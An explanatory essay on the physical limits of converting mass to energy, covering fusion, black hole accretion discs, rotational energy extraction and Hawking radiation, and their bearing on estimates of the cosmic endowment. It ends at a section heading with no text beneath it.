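# Physical limits on converting mass to energy and the value of the cosmic endowment

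## Rest energy, fusion and the estimates based on starlight

Matter has energy because it has mass. Physicists call this rest energy, since a body has it even when it is not moving. Albert Einstein's formula E = mc² gives the amount as mass times the square of the speed of light. Everyday processes release almost none of it. Burning coal, for example, releases less than a billionth. Fusion, the reaction that powers the stars, releases about 0.7% of the rest energy of the hydrogen it consumes. Matter spiralling into a rapidly rotating black hole could release up to 42%, and an evaporating black hole would in principle release nearly all the rest energy of the matter that fell in.

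These percentages affect estimates of how much a civilization that began on Earth could eventually do if it spread through space and used what it found there. Philosophers and physicists have studied this question since about 2000. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, both formerly at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, produced several of the best-known estimates. Each estimate depends on the amount of matter available, the share of its rest energy that some process can extract, and what a civilization could do with one joule.

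### One kilogram, and everything within reach

Light travels at 2.998 × 10^8 metres per second, so for one kilogram the formula gives

E = 1 kg × (2.998 × 10^8 m/s)² ≈ 9 × 10^16 joules,

about the yield of a 21-megaton bomb. Humanity uses roughly 6 × 10^20 joules of primary energy a year, which equals the rest energy of some seven tonnes of anything at all, sand included. The formula also works in reverse. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10^26 watts and therefore grows lighter by more than four million tonnes every second.

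Conversion efficiency is the energy a process releases divided by the rest energy of the matter it uses up, so it depends heavily on which matter counts as used. Fusion in the Sun is 0.7% efficient counting only the hydrogen that fuses, but about 0.07% counting the whole Sun, most of which does not fuse during its ten billion years of steady burning.

Any such efficiency applies to the cosmic endowment. In *Cosmic endowment*, an entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) defines this as all the stars that probes from Earth could reach, and more broadly as all the matter and energy available there. It is finite because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the cosmic event horizon, because the distance to them grows too fast. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places this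 horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, which means that light now arriving from galaxies at that distance has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field already lie beyond the horizon, though astronomers can still see them as they were in the past.

Probes travel slower than light, so they can reach fewer galaxies than light can. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, computed the paths of probes through the expanding universe for several launch speeds. At 50% of light speed, a probe can reach galaxies that are now up to 1.24 billion parsecs (about 4 billion light years) away, a region that contains about 116 million bright galaxies. The count rises to 762 million at 80% of light speed and 4.13 billion at 99%. It rises this steeply because the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of the distance.

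### Why ordinary matter does not turn into radiation

A kilogram of sand holds the energy of a large hydrogen bomb, but a conservation law prevents the sand from simply turning into light. Protons and neutrons are baryons, and in every reaction observed so far, the number of baryons minus the number of antibaryons has stayed the same. This difference, called the baryon number, is zero for light, so a proton cannot turn into light alone. Nor can it decay into a lighter baryon, because it is the lightest one.

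A proton and an antiproton can annihilate without breaking the law, because the antiproton counts as minus one and their total is zero. But nature supplies hardly any antimatter, and making it takes at least as much energy as its annihilation returns, so it is not a source of energy. It can still serve as a very compact fuel, and Armstrong and Sandberg consider using it to brake their fastest probes, counting the energy needed to make it in their energy budget.

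The law may not be exact. Many theories that try to unify the forces of nature predict that protons eventually decay, though no experiment has observed this. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) puts the proton's lifetime at 10^34 years or more. A kilogram of matter contains about 6 × 10^26 protons and neutrons, so even with the shortest lifetime in that range it would lose about one every 17 million years, which is far too slow to be a practical source of power.

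Chemical and nuclear reactions release binding energy. For a nucleus, this is the work needed to pull it apart, which equals the energy released when it forms from separate particles. The nucleus has less mass than those particles, and the difference is the released energy divided by c². Reactions rearrange the same baryons into more tightly bound groups and release the difference in binding energy. Even the most tightly bound nuclei have released only about 8.8 million electronvolts (MeV) per baryon, out of a rest energy of about 939 MeV, so nuclear reactions can release at most just under 1% of the rest energy.

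### From hydrogen to helium, and on to iron

Hydrogen is the best starting point, because its nucleus is a single proton with no binding energy spent yet. In the Sun, a chain of reactions turns four hydrogen atoms into one helium atom. Two of the four protons become neutrons along the way, which leaves the baryon count at four. The efficiency follows from the measured masses, in atomic mass units (u):

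- four hydrogen atoms: 4 × 1.007825 u = 4.031300 u
- one helium-4 atom: 4.002603 u
- mass that has gone: 0.028697 u

Dividing the last figure by the first gives 0.0071, so fusion releases 0.71% of the hydrogen's rest energy. A kilogram of hydrogen leaves about 993 grams of helium. Forming each helium atom releases 26.7 MeV. In the Sun, neutrinos carry off about 2% of that energy, and no collector would catch this part because neutrinos pass through almost everything.

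Helium can fuse further, to carbon, oxygen and heavier elements up to around iron. Iron-56 has the lowest mass per baryon of any nucleus, and fusion beyond it absorbs energy. Fifty-six hydrogen atoms weigh 56.4382 u and one iron-56 atom weighs 55.9349 u, a difference of 0.5033 u, or 0.89%. Fusing hydrogen to helium releases four-fifths of the energy available from fusion. The later steps, which require far higher temperatures, release the remaining fifth, equivalent to 0.18% of the hydrogen's mass.

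Fission releases energy because nuclei much heavier than iron gain binding energy when they split. Armstrong and Sandberg, who needed these figures for rocket engines, take the energy released by splitting a uranium-235 nucleus to be about 200 MeV, or 0.092% of its rest energy of 218,943 MeV. They also calculate that fusing deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen that most experimental reactors aim to use, releases 17.59 MeV from 4,685 MeV of fuel. This is about half the efficiency of fusing ordinary hydrogen, since both fuels are already partly bound and one neutron leaves the reaction unbound. Chemical reactions only rearrange the outer electrons of atoms and involve energies millions of times smaller.

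| Process | Matter in the denominator | Share of rest energy released | Joules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning carbon | carbon and oxygen | 0.00000001% | 9 × 10^6 |
| Fission of uranium-235 | uranium | 0.092% | 8.3 × 10^13 |
| Deuterium–tritium fusion | deuterium and tritium | 0.375% | 3.4 × 10^14 |
| Hydrogen to helium | hydrogen | 0.71% | 6.4 × 10^14 |
| Hydrogen to iron | hydrogen | 0.89% | 8.0 × 10^14 |
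| Complete conversion | any matter | 100% | 9.0 × 10^16 |

### Bostrom's two estimates

The obvious way to use fusion at the scale of a galaxy is to collect starlight. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson described a system of collectors, now called a Dyson sphere, that would surround a star and capture most of its output. The realistic version is a swarm of separate mirrors and panels in orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg sketch one at Mercury's distance from the Sun, built from material mined from Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, spread over the whole sphere, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. In their model the first panels power the mining for the next ones, so the swarm grows exponentially and the planet is completely dismantled in 31 years. They assume that a third of the captured sunlight is converted to usable power.

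Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, used stars in this way to ask how many possible lives go unlived while humanity delays its spread into space. He limited himself to the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around the Milky Way, on the ground that in a larger region it is harder to be sure no other civilization gets there first. The calculation has four steps:

1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
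2. The resources of one star can support 10^42 computer operations per second. The figure comes from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury on planet-sized computers built with molecular nanotechnology. All the stars together then support 10^55.
3. A human brain performs at most about 10^17 operations per second, and simulating a suitable environment for it adds little. Dividing gives 10^38 simulated people alive at any one time.
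4. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay forfeits 10^38 lives, or some 10^29 per second.

For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he gives a second count with 10^10 biological humans around each star. It still comes to more than 10^13 lives for every second of delay. (His moral, that raising the odds of ever getting there matters far more than hurrying, depends on the numbers being huge and hardly at all on their exact size.)

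Bostrom knew of a much higher estimate by Milan Ćirković, who used the rate at which entropy increases in the supercluster to put the loss at 10^46 or more lives per century. Bostrom did not use it as his lower bound because it assumes that a civilization could use all of that lost order, and no known technology comes close to doing so. He preferred mechanisms that someone had at least outlined on paper. That was reasonable for his purpose, but it left open how much energy other mechanisms might supply.

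Eleven years later, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* widened the region to everything probes could reach. Its passage *How big is the cosmic endowment* gives 6 × 10^18 stars for probes at 50% of light speed and 2 × 10^20 at 99%. Dividing these figures by Armstrong and Sandberg's corresponding galaxy counts gives about 5 × 10^10 stars per galaxy in both cases, so the two calculations agree. Yudkowsky's entry gives 4 × 10^20 stars, which is close enough given that estimates in this field are uncertain by whole powers of ten.

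The computing power per star now comes from physics, where the earlier paper had relied on a particular design. Erasing one bit of information must give off a minimum of heat, kT ln 2, in which k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature of the surroundings. This is the Landauer limit. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A Dyson sphere around a star like the Sun collects on the order of 10^26 watts, enough for some 10^47 erasures per second, and Bostrom counts each erasure as one operation. From there:

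- 10^47 operations per second × 10^20 stars = 10^67 operations per second
- 10^67 × 10^18 seconds, the time for which a typical star keeps shining = 10^85 operations
- one emulated brain at 10^18 operations per second, for a hundred years = 10^27 operations
- 10^85 ÷ 10^27 = 10^58 human lives

The total in the third line may be too high by a few powers of ten, because estimates for brain emulation usually count arithmetic operations, and each of these erases many bits in conventional hardware. Bostrom's other choices lower the total. He assumes room temperature and ordinary irreversible computing, and he leaves out additional sources of energy, naming dark matter as an example. He also estimates 10^35 biological lives, assuming that a tenth of the stars have a habitable planet with a billion people on it for a billion years. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, a report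 for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, treats both numbers as an update of the 2003 paper and calls the assumptions extremely conservative.

The 2014 estimate includes twenty million times as many stars as the 2003 estimate and a hundred thousand times as much computing per star, but the same energy per star. Both count only the starlight that collectors can catch, as does the Arbital entry, which links the older figure of 10^42 operations per second to solar panels around a star.

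### How little of a star becomes light

A star like the Sun converts less than 0.1% of its mass to starlight. Sandberg and colleagues multiply the Sun's brightness by a life of ten billion years and get the energy equivalent of 1.35 × 10^27 kilograms, or 0.068% of the Sun's mass. Bostrom's inputs of 10^26 watts for 10^18 seconds give nearly the same fraction, 10^44 joules out of a rest energy of 1.8 × 10^47 joules for one solar mass. These fractions are about a tenth of the 0.7% for fusion because only the core is hot enough to fuse hydrogen. In a star like the Sun, the layers above do not mix with the core, so about nine-tenths of the mass does not fuse during the steady phase.

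Newberry, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, likewise says that less than 0.1% of stellar mass will ever leave as starlight. This looks too low for a star's whole life. When the Sun's core runs out of hydrogen, the Sun will swell into a giant, fuse much more hydrogen outside the core, and leave behind a carbon and oxygen white dwarf with about half its present mass. All the hydrogen that was in that half will have fused, releasing a little under 0.3% of the Sun's original mass as energy. The smallest red dwarfs convert an even larger share because they mix all the way through and can burn nearly all their hydrogen, though this takes trillions of years. The 0.07% in the published estimates is best read as the yield of the steady phase, when a star is fusing hydrogen in its core.

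Instead of waiting for a star to fuse its hydrogen, a civilization could also extract the hydrogen and fuse it in purpose-built reactors that capture almost all of the energy. The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes this approach, called star lifting, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* Newborn stars are about 71% hydrogen by mass, so fusing all of it to helium would release 0.5% of the star's rest energy, about seven times the steady-phase figure. Lifting the whole Sun out of its own gravity would take somewhat less than 10^42 joules, about a thousandth of what fusing the hydrogen would yield, so the energy required is not an obstacle, though building the machinery might be.

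Fusion releases less than 1% of hydrogen's rest energy, even if every atom is fused all the way to iron. The remaining energy stays in the same number of baryons as before. Newberry notes in a footnote that feeding matter into black holes may be far more efficient.

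## Energy from matter falling into black holes and from their rotation

A black hole is a region that not even light can escape, and its boundary is called the horizon. The hole's gravity can bind matter far more tightly than nuclear forces can. A proton circling just outside the horizon has given up much of its energy on the way down, but it is still a proton, so releasing this energy doesn't violate the conservation of baryon number. When the proton falls in, the hole gains less mass than the proton had far away, and the difference can leave as radiation.

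A black hole can also store energy in its rotation, and some of that energy can be extracted. Physicists measure the rotation by the spin, a = cJ/(GM²), where J is the hole's angular momentum, M its mass and G the gravitational constant. The spin ranges from 0 for a non-rotating hole to a maximum of 1. A rotating hole without electric charge is called a Kerr black hole, after Roy Kerr, who found the equations for it in 1963. Real holes should be close to Kerr black holes, because a charged hole quickly attracts opposite charges.

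### How a disc of falling matter radiates

Gas falling toward a black hole usually has some sideways motion, so it settles into orbit and forms a flat disc. The inner parts of the disc circle faster than the outer parts, and the resulting friction, mostly from tangled magnetic fields, heats the gas and passes angular momentum outward. As the hot gas radiates energy and loses angular momentum, it sinks to a slightly smaller orbit, where the process repeats.

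This slow descent ends at the innermost stable circular orbit. Closer in, no circular orbit is stable, and the gas plunges through the horizon too quickly to radiate much more. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland draw the consequence that the disc's total output is simply the binding energy at this last orbit, the energy needed to lift the matter from there back to a great distance. The details of the friction do not affect it. As a share of the rest energy of the matter fed in, the output is

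efficiency = 1 − √(1 − 2/(3r)),

where r is the radius of the last stable orbit in units of GM/c², about 1.5 kilometres for each solar mass in the hole.

- Without spin, r = 6 and the efficiency is 1 − √(8/9) = 5.7%.
- At maximal spin, r = 1 and the efficiency is 1 − 1/√3 = 42.3%.

Spin increases the energy released because a rotating hole drags the space around it, which lets matter orbiting in the same direction stay in a stable orbit much closer in. Matter orbiting the other way plunges from r = 9 and releases only 3.8% of its mass as energy. Even without spin, a kilogram of hydrogen falling into a hole releases eight times as much energy as fusing it to helium.

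These figures assume a thin disc that radiates its heat as fast as friction produces it. *Fundamental Concepts* (2018) describes how the efficiency can fall far below them. If the gas is sparse and has little angular momentum, it falls in before radiating much. If the gas arrives too fast, the disc becomes so dense that it traps its own light and carries it into the hole. The power also has a ceiling, called the Eddington limit, above which the pressure of the escaping light pushes the fuel away. For a hole of ten solar masses, this limit is roughly 300,000 times the power of the Sun. To reach it at 32% efficiency, the hole would have to consume about twice the Moon's mass each year.

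Magnetic fields can raise the output above the standard figures. In simulations from *Energy Extraction from a Black Hole* (2024), thin discs with very strong fields radiated 50 to 100% more than a standard disc around the same hole.

### Thorne's limit on the spin

Matter falling in from a disc carries angular momentum, so the black hole spins faster as it grows. *Accreting Black Holes* (2018) gives the simplest case, in which a hole that starts without spin reaches a = 1 when its mass has grown by a factor of √6, or about 2.4.

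Thorne (1974), in *Disk-Accretion onto a Black Hole. II. Evolution of the Hole*, added the effect of light from the disc falling into the hole. A black hole captures photons moving against its rotation more easily than photons moving with it, so the captured light tends to slow the rotation. This effect balances the spin-up from infalling matter at a spin of about 0.998.

A small change in spin near 1 moves the last stable orbit a lot. At a spin of 0.998, the orbit lies at r = 1.24 and the binding energy there is 32% of the rest energy, compared with 42% at maximal spin. Thorne's figure for the energy that escapes is 30%, because the hole captures some of the light.

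Thorne's spin limit depends on how the disc behaves, so it is not a law of nature like a ≤ 1. Mummery (2025), in *Black hole-disc coevolution in the presence of magnetic fields*, included the light that gas emits during its final plunge and found that this lowers the limit to about 0.99. The last stable orbit then yields 26%, plus whatever the plunging gas adds. *The effect of stellar rotation on black hole mass and spin* (2023) adopts a higher limit of 0.9994 for thick discs that feed a hole at ten times the Eddington rate. For a thin disc, about 30% is a more realistic figure than 42%.

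### How much energy the rotation holds

Stephen Hawking proved in the early 1970s that the area of a black hole's horizon can never shrink in any process that obeys classical physics. This area theorem sets the limit on how much rotational energy anyone can extract. Pinochet (2025), in *Rotating black holes*, derives the limit with school algebra. The horizon's area is

A = (8πG²M²/c⁴) × (1 + √(1 − a²)).

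For a hole of mass M₁ at maximal spin, the bracket equals 1. Once the hole has lost all its spin and its mass has fallen to M₂, the bracket equals 2. The area cannot have shrunk, so 2M₂² ≥ M₁², and M₂ is at least M₁/√2, or 70.7% of M₁. At most 29.3% of the hole's original mass can therefore leave as energy.

The mass that must stay behind is called the irreducible mass. At any spin it equals M × √((1 + √(1 − a²))/2), the mass of a non-spinning hole with the same horizon area. A process that leaves the area unchanged is reversible and wastes no rotational energy. Any growth in the area turns some of the rotational energy into irreducible mass, and no classical process can recover it.

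The energy from a disc and the energy from rotation are shares of different masses. The disc's percentage refers to the matter fed in, and the rotational percentage refers to the hole itself. The standard formulas give:

| Spin | Last stable orbit (GM/c²) | Released by the disc, share of the matter fed in | Stored in rotation, share of the hole's mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5.7% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4.23 | 8.2% | 3.4% |
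| 0.9 | 2.32 | 15.6% | 15.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.45 | 26.4% | 24.5% |
| 0.998 | 1.24 | 32.1% | 27.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 42.3% | 29.3% |

Most of the rotational energy is available only at high spin. A black hole with half the maximum spin holds just 3.4% of its mass as rotational energy. A black hole of ten solar masses at maximal spin could release 2.9 solar masses of energy, about as much as 4,000 stars like the Sun radiate during their steady phase.

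### The Penrose process

The ergosphere is the region just outside a rotating hole's horizon where the hole drags space around so strongly that nothing can stand still. At maximal spin it extends from r = 1 to r = 2 in the equatorial plane. Because the ergosphere lies outside the horizon, an object can enter it and leave again.

Roger Penrose found in 1969 that this makes it possible to extract rotational energy. Seen from far away, an object's total energy is its rest energy plus its energy of motion, minus the energy it would take to lift it out. As Pinochet explains, inside the ergosphere the last term can outweigh the other two, so that the total is negative. Penrose imagined a particle that enters the ergosphere and splits there. One fragment falls into the hole on an orbit of negative energy, and the other escapes. Energy is conserved, so

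energy in = energy of captured fragment + energy of escaping fragment.

If the captured fragment has energy −e, the escaping one carries away the original energy plus e. The hole's mass drops by e/c², and its rotation slows.

Ruffini, Prakapenia and colleagues (2024), in *On the single versus the repetitive Penrose process*, calculated the energy gained when a particle falls from rest toward a maximally spinning black hole and splits. The gain is 14.5% of the particle's original energy if it splits at r = 1.2, but only 7.7% at r = 1.5 and 1.2% at r = 1.9. The gain reaches its theoretical maximum if the particle splits at the horizon. Afshar, Alipour and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Induced Termination of the Repetitive Penrose Process in Rotating Simpson-Visser Black Holes*, give this maximum as (√2 − 1)/2, or 20.7%.

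The usual objection to the Penrose process is that the fragments must fly apart at more than half the speed of light, which no ordinary break-up achieves. Ruffini and colleagues reply, correctly, that the equations have solutions that meet this condition. But in their own example, the two fragments have only 2.1% and 1.6% of the original particle's mass, so the split itself has already turned 96% of the rest energy into motion. The 20.7% maximum is reached only when the whole particle becomes light. Anyone who could convert matter this completely would have little need for a black hole. The Penrose process shows that a black hole's rotational energy can be extracted, but it is not a way to get energy from ordinary matter.

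### Why repeating the process fails

In their 1973 textbook *Gravitation*, Charles Misner, Kip Thorne and John Wheeler imagined a city on a rigid frame around a rotating black hole. Shuttles carry the city's garbage down and eject it into orbits of negative energy, then return with enough energy to drive a generator. The city could apparently keep generating power this way until the hole stopped rotating.

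Ruffini and colleagues calculated what would happen if every split had the same effect as the first. After about 246 particles, each with 1% of the hole's mass, the hole would stop rotating and have 64% of its original mass. This is impossible, because the area theorem requires the hole to keep at least 70.7% of that mass.

A companion paper by Ruffini, Bianco and colleagues (2024), *The role of the irreducible mass in repetitive Penrose energy extraction processes*, recalculated the hole's mass and spin after every split. The first particle to split at r = 1.2 extracts 0.145% of the hole's mass, while the irreducible mass grows by more than ten times that amount. The sequence ends after eight particles, when the spin has dropped to 0.991 and a particle falling from rest can no longer turn around at r = 1.2. The total gain is 1.16% of the hole's original mass. Splits at r = 1.9 can continue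 for 34 rounds but extract only 0.42%.

Dividing these gains by the drop in extractable energy shows that about 24% of the rotational energy the hole loses reaches the outside at r = 1.2, and less than 3% does at r = 1.9. The rest becomes irreducible mass. These results are for splits at a fixed distance, and moving the splits outward as the spin falls would prolong the sequence. The same paper cites a more efficient process, using electric and magnetic fields, in which the irreducible mass grows by only 1 to 10% of the energy extracted.

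### Magnetic fields and waves

Roger Blandford and Roman Znajek proposed a magnetic method of extracting a black hole's rotational energy in 1977. A disc around the hole holds magnetic field lines in place so that they pass through the horizon. The rotation of space twists the lines into spirals, which push outward like springs and carry energy away in two narrow jets. No particle has to split, and discs naturally contain magnetic fields, so many astrophysicists think this process powers the jets observed from the centres of galaxies. Its power grows with the square of the magnetic flux through the horizon and, roughly, with the square of the hole's rotation rate.

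Tchekhovskoy, Narayan and McKinney (2011), in *Efficient Generation of Jets from Magnetically Arrested Accretion*, simulated discs that bring in more magnetic flux than the black hole can take. The excess flux builds up outside the hole and holds back the gas. The energy flowing out in jets and winds was about 30% of the rest energy of the gas falling in at a spin of 0.5, and about 140% at a spin of 0.99.

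An output above 100% breaks no physical law, because the percentage compares the energy released with the mass of the gas alone. For each kilogram of gas that fell in, the energy equivalent of 1.4 kilograms came out, and the hole became 0.4 kilograms lighter. The hole's irreducible mass still grew, as the area theorem requires. The extra energy came from the hole's rotation, so the output can stay above 100% only while the hole spins fast enough.

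More recent simulations gave even higher figures. Nathanail (2026), in *Black hole Limits Redefined*, started with stronger fields around a hole of spin 0.9375. In the most extreme run, the field stopped the gas at about r = 5 and almost nothing fell in. Jet power averaged more than 170 times the rest energy of the infalling gas and reached 400 times while the gas was held back. The ratio is this high largely because so little gas fell in. A hole with that spin can still give up no more than 18% of its own mass. The blocked phase lasted 3,000 times as long as light takes to travel GM/c², or about 0.15 seconds for a hole of ten solar masses. Nathanail leaves open whether such a state lasts longer.

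A civilization would also have to capture the energy. In the thin discs studied in *Energy Extraction from a Black Hole*, only 10 to 70% of the power that the field drew from the hole went into the jet. A collector aimed only at the jets would miss the rest, which may drive winds or heat the disc.

Waves can also extract rotational energy, an effect called superradiance. Sandberg explains in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the hole absorbs part of a passing wave, and the rest comes out with more energy than the whole wave had before. The wave must oscillate slowly compared with the hole's rotation, which for a hole of ten solar masses means radio waves with a frequency of about a kilohertz. Each pass adds a few per cent at most, but a mirror around the hole would keep reflecting the wave back, and its energy would grow exponentially. Physicists call this arrangement a black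 hole bomb. Sandberg doubts that any normal material could contain the energy, which builds up very fast.

### Adding the two together

Energy from the disc and energy from the rotation can be combined, provided each percentage is applied to the right mass. Take a hole at maximal spin. One kilogram of matter releases 42.3% of its rest energy in the disc, and the other 57.7% adds to the mass of the hole. Matter from the last stable orbit brings exactly enough angular momentum to keep the spin at 1, so 29.3% of the added mass is again rotational energy. In an ideal, reversible process all of it could come out:

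- released by the disc: 42.3%
- recovered from the rotation: 29.3% of 57.7% = 16.9%
- total: 1 − (1/√3 × 1/√2) = 1 − 1/√6 = 59.2%

At Thorne's limit, captured light keeps the black hole's spin at 0.998. The disc then releases 32.1% of the infalling mass-energy, and extracting the rotational energy yields 27.1% of the remaining 67.9%, or 18.4%, for a total of about 50%. Using Thorne's figure of 30% for the light that escapes lowers the total by only about one percentage point, because some of the captured energy can also be recovered.

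Both totals are calculated from the standard formulas, and nobody has shown a machine that could reach them. The formulas also apply to a complete cycle if light capture is ignored. A hole that starts without spin must consume 1.85 times its initial mass to reach maximal spin. If a reversible process then removes all the rotational energy, the full cycle releases 60% of the fuel's rest energy, almost the same as before.

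The area theorem does not forbid a higher yield from infalling matter. In a 1969 paper excerpted in *Selected topics on* (Ruffini, Sigismondi and colleagues, 2025), Penrose imagined slowly lowering a mass on a "light, inextensible, unbreakable" rope. By the time the mass reached the edge of the ergosphere, the people holding the rope would have recovered its entire rest energy as work. No such rope exists, and Penrose called a version that also extracts rotational energy "hardly a practical method". Discs are less efficient, but they form naturally wherever gas circles a black hole. In the ideal case at maximal spin, 41% of the fuel's rest energy ends up as irreducible mass, which only the hole's evaporation could release.

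### Why Sandberg prefers black holes

In the same interview, Sandberg calls black holes the best energy source for the time after the stars have burned out, mainly because any matter can fuel them. Fusion needs light elements, but a disc can extract energy from burnt-out stars, unwanted planets, old cars and space probes. The energy comes from the matter's fall, so its composition does not affect the yield. A large Dyson sphere around the disc would collect the radiation. Sandberg puts the yield at "almost up to 40%" for a rapidly spinning hole, which is close to the theoretical maximum and above the 30% possible under Thorne's limit.

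Even 30% efficiency would be more than 400 times the share of its mass that the Sun will turn into light during its steady phase. A white dwarf has little fusion energy left, but as fuel for a black hole it would yield as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen. Taking one apart against its own gravity would use less than a thousandth of its rest energy.

A civilization could start with a black hole that spins slowly, since the fuel itself spins the hole up. It would have to bring the fuel to the hole and feed it in at a rate that keeps the disc thin. It could start before the stars die. Sandberg suggests that dumping matter into black holes could make galaxies shine much more brightly than their stars do now. He thinks the method could keep working until protons decay, which he places more than 10^36 years in the future.

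## Hawking radiation and the prospect of near-total conversion

In classical physics, a black hole's irreducible mass can never leave the hole, but quantum theory implies that it can. *Primordial black hole constraints with Hawking radiation* (2022) recounts that Stephen Hawking argued in 1974 that a black hole emits particles as if it were a hot body, and should lose mass as a result. Every black hole would then have a finite lifetime, over which its whole mass would turn into radiation. No telescope has detected this Hawking radiation, and every known black hole should be far too cold for it to be visible, but most physicists accept the calculation.

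### Why the horizon can shrink and protons can disappear

The area theorem assumes that whatever crosses the horizon has positive local energy density. Quantum fields violate this assumption. Space near a horizon looks empty to someone falling in, but a distant observer detects thermal radiation from it. The radiation carries energy outward while an equal amount of negative energy flows into the black hole, so the hole loses mass and its horizon shrinks. Total entropy still increases, because the radiation has more entropy than the hole loses.

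Evaporation does not conserve the number of protons and neutrons (the baryon number). It does conserve electric charge, because a charged hole has an electric field outside it that favours the emission of particles with the same charge. Baryon number produces no such field. Ong (2026) points out in *The Forgetful Black Hole* that in the standard theory, two non-rotating holes of equal mass have the same temperature and brightness, however they reached that mass. A hole made from hydrogen therefore emits as many antiprotons as protons.

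A simple energy calculation leads to the same conclusion. A black hole made from the Sun would contain about 10^57 baryons, but it would be too cold to emit protons until it had shrunk to roughly 5 × 10^10 kilograms. By then it would have enough energy left for only 3 × 10^37 protons.

### A hole of a billion kilograms

The simplest formulas treat a non-rotating hole as a perfectly black sphere that emits only light. For a hole of mass M, with ħ the reduced Planck constant, they give:

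- temperature: T = ħc³/(8πGkM)
- power: P = ħc⁶/(15360πG²M²)
- lifetime: t = 5120πG²M³/(ħc⁴)

Halving a black hole's mass doubles its temperature, quadruples its power and cuts its remaining lifetime to an eighth. A black hole of 10^9 kilograms, the mass of a cube of water 100 metres on a side, would emit about 4 × 10^14 watts and last about 2,700 years. Feeding it 4 grams of matter per second would keep its mass steady. That matter would have to pass through a horizon with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-18 metres, more than 500 times smaller than a proton.

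These formulas greatly underestimate the power of such a hot hole. Its typical particle energy, kT, is about 10.6 billion electronvolts (GeV), eleven times the rest energy of a proton, so the hole emits many kinds of particles besides light. *Primordial Black Holes* (Ukwatta, Stump and colleagues, 2015) adds up the contributions of electrons and their heavier relatives, neutrinos, quarks, photons and gluons. It finds that a 10^9 kilogram hole loses 0.66 kilograms per second, a rate that rises as the hole shrinks, and lasts 13 to 16 years. *Are Black Hole Starships Possible?* (Crane and Westmoreland, 2009) uses a slightly different formula and finds a mass loss of 0.626 kilograms per second, a power of 5.6 × 10^16 watts and a lifetime of 16 to 17 years. That power is about 160 times the simplest estimate and 3,000 times humanity's present energy use.

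At the other extreme, a hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of 6 × 10^-8 kelvin, a power of about 10^-28 watts and a lifetime of about 10^67 years. At present it would grow, because it would absorb about 2,000 watts from the cosmic microwave background, the 2.7-kelvin radiation left over from the early universe. According to *Low-Energy Neutrinos from Primordial Black Holes* (2025), any hole heavier than 4.5 × 10^22 kilograms, or about 60% of the Moon's mass, currently gains more from the background than it emits. The expansion of the universe will cool the background below the solar-mass hole's temperature in roughly 300 billion years, a negligible delay compared with 10^67 years.

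*A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) dismisses Hawking radiation as a power source because it releases energy too slowly. This objection applies to black holes left by dead stars. Only a very small black hole releases energy fast enough to be useful, and nobody has found one.

### How much of the energy could be captured

Evaporation releases all of a black hole's mass as energy, but the energy carried by neutrinos would be lost. According to notes on Sandberg's draft book *Grand Futures*, this loss is about half of the total. Published calculations show that the neutrino share depends strongly on the black hole's temperature.

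Assuming two types of massless neutrino, Don Page calculated in *Particle Emission Rates from a Black Hole* (1976) that black holes much heavier than 10^14 kilograms emit 81% of their power as neutrinos, 17% as light and 2% as gravitational waves. Bambeck and Hiscock, in *Effects of nonzero neutrino masses on black hole evaporation* (2005), raise the neutrino share to 87% for three types. They also note that neutrinos have mass, so the coldest black holes may be unable to emit any. In that case, a solar-mass black hole would last 1.16 × 10^67 years and emit about nine-tenths of its energy as light.

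For hotter holes, with kT between about 1 MeV and 1 GeV, *The impact of Hawking radiation from primordial black holes on recombination* (2026) gives a neutrino share of 40 to 50%, which agrees with the figure of one half. Bambeck and Hiscock's coefficients give 55% for a hole at 20 MeV.

The hottest holes emit few neutrinos directly. *Constraints on Primordial Black Holes From Big Bang Nucleosynthesis Revisited* (2020) puts the direct share at 5.5% of the energy, with about 73% going into quarks and gluons. These immediately form other particles, including many pions, which produce more neutrinos when they decay. *Microscopic Black Holes and Cosmic Shells* estimates that neutrinos from the decays carry 32% of the total, on top of 5% emitted directly. Photons carry 24%, and most of the rest goes to electrons and positrons. This calculation is for holes about a hundred times hotter than the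 10^9 kilogram hole, but that hole also emits mostly quarks and gluons, so it should lose a similar share of its energy to neutrinos.

| Mass of the hole | kT | Power | Lifetime | Energy lost to neutrinos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^30 kg (the Sun) | 5 × 10^-12 eV | 10^-28 W | 10^67 years | possibly none |
| 10^17 kg | 100 eV | 0.5 W | 2 × 10^26 years | 87% |
| 5 × 10^11 kg | 20 MeV | 3 × 10^10 W | 14 billion years | 40–55% |
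| 10^9 kg | 11 GeV | 6 × 10^16 W | about 15 years | nearly 40% |

Crane and Westmoreland call the neutrino loss minor for the holes they consider, but this is true only of the neutrinos a hole emits directly. A shield could in principle stop the pions before they decay, but most of the pions from a 10^9 kilogram hole would decay within the first kilometre or two. A wall that can withstand a megawatt per square metre, enough to make it glow at 2,000 kelvin, would have to be about 70 kilometres away.

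A civilization could therefore capture about 60% of the fuel's rest energy as heat, but engines would turn only part of that heat into work. The 60% is close to the 59% that an ideal disc and the hole's rotation could release together, and about twice the 30% from a realistic disc.

### Making a small hole

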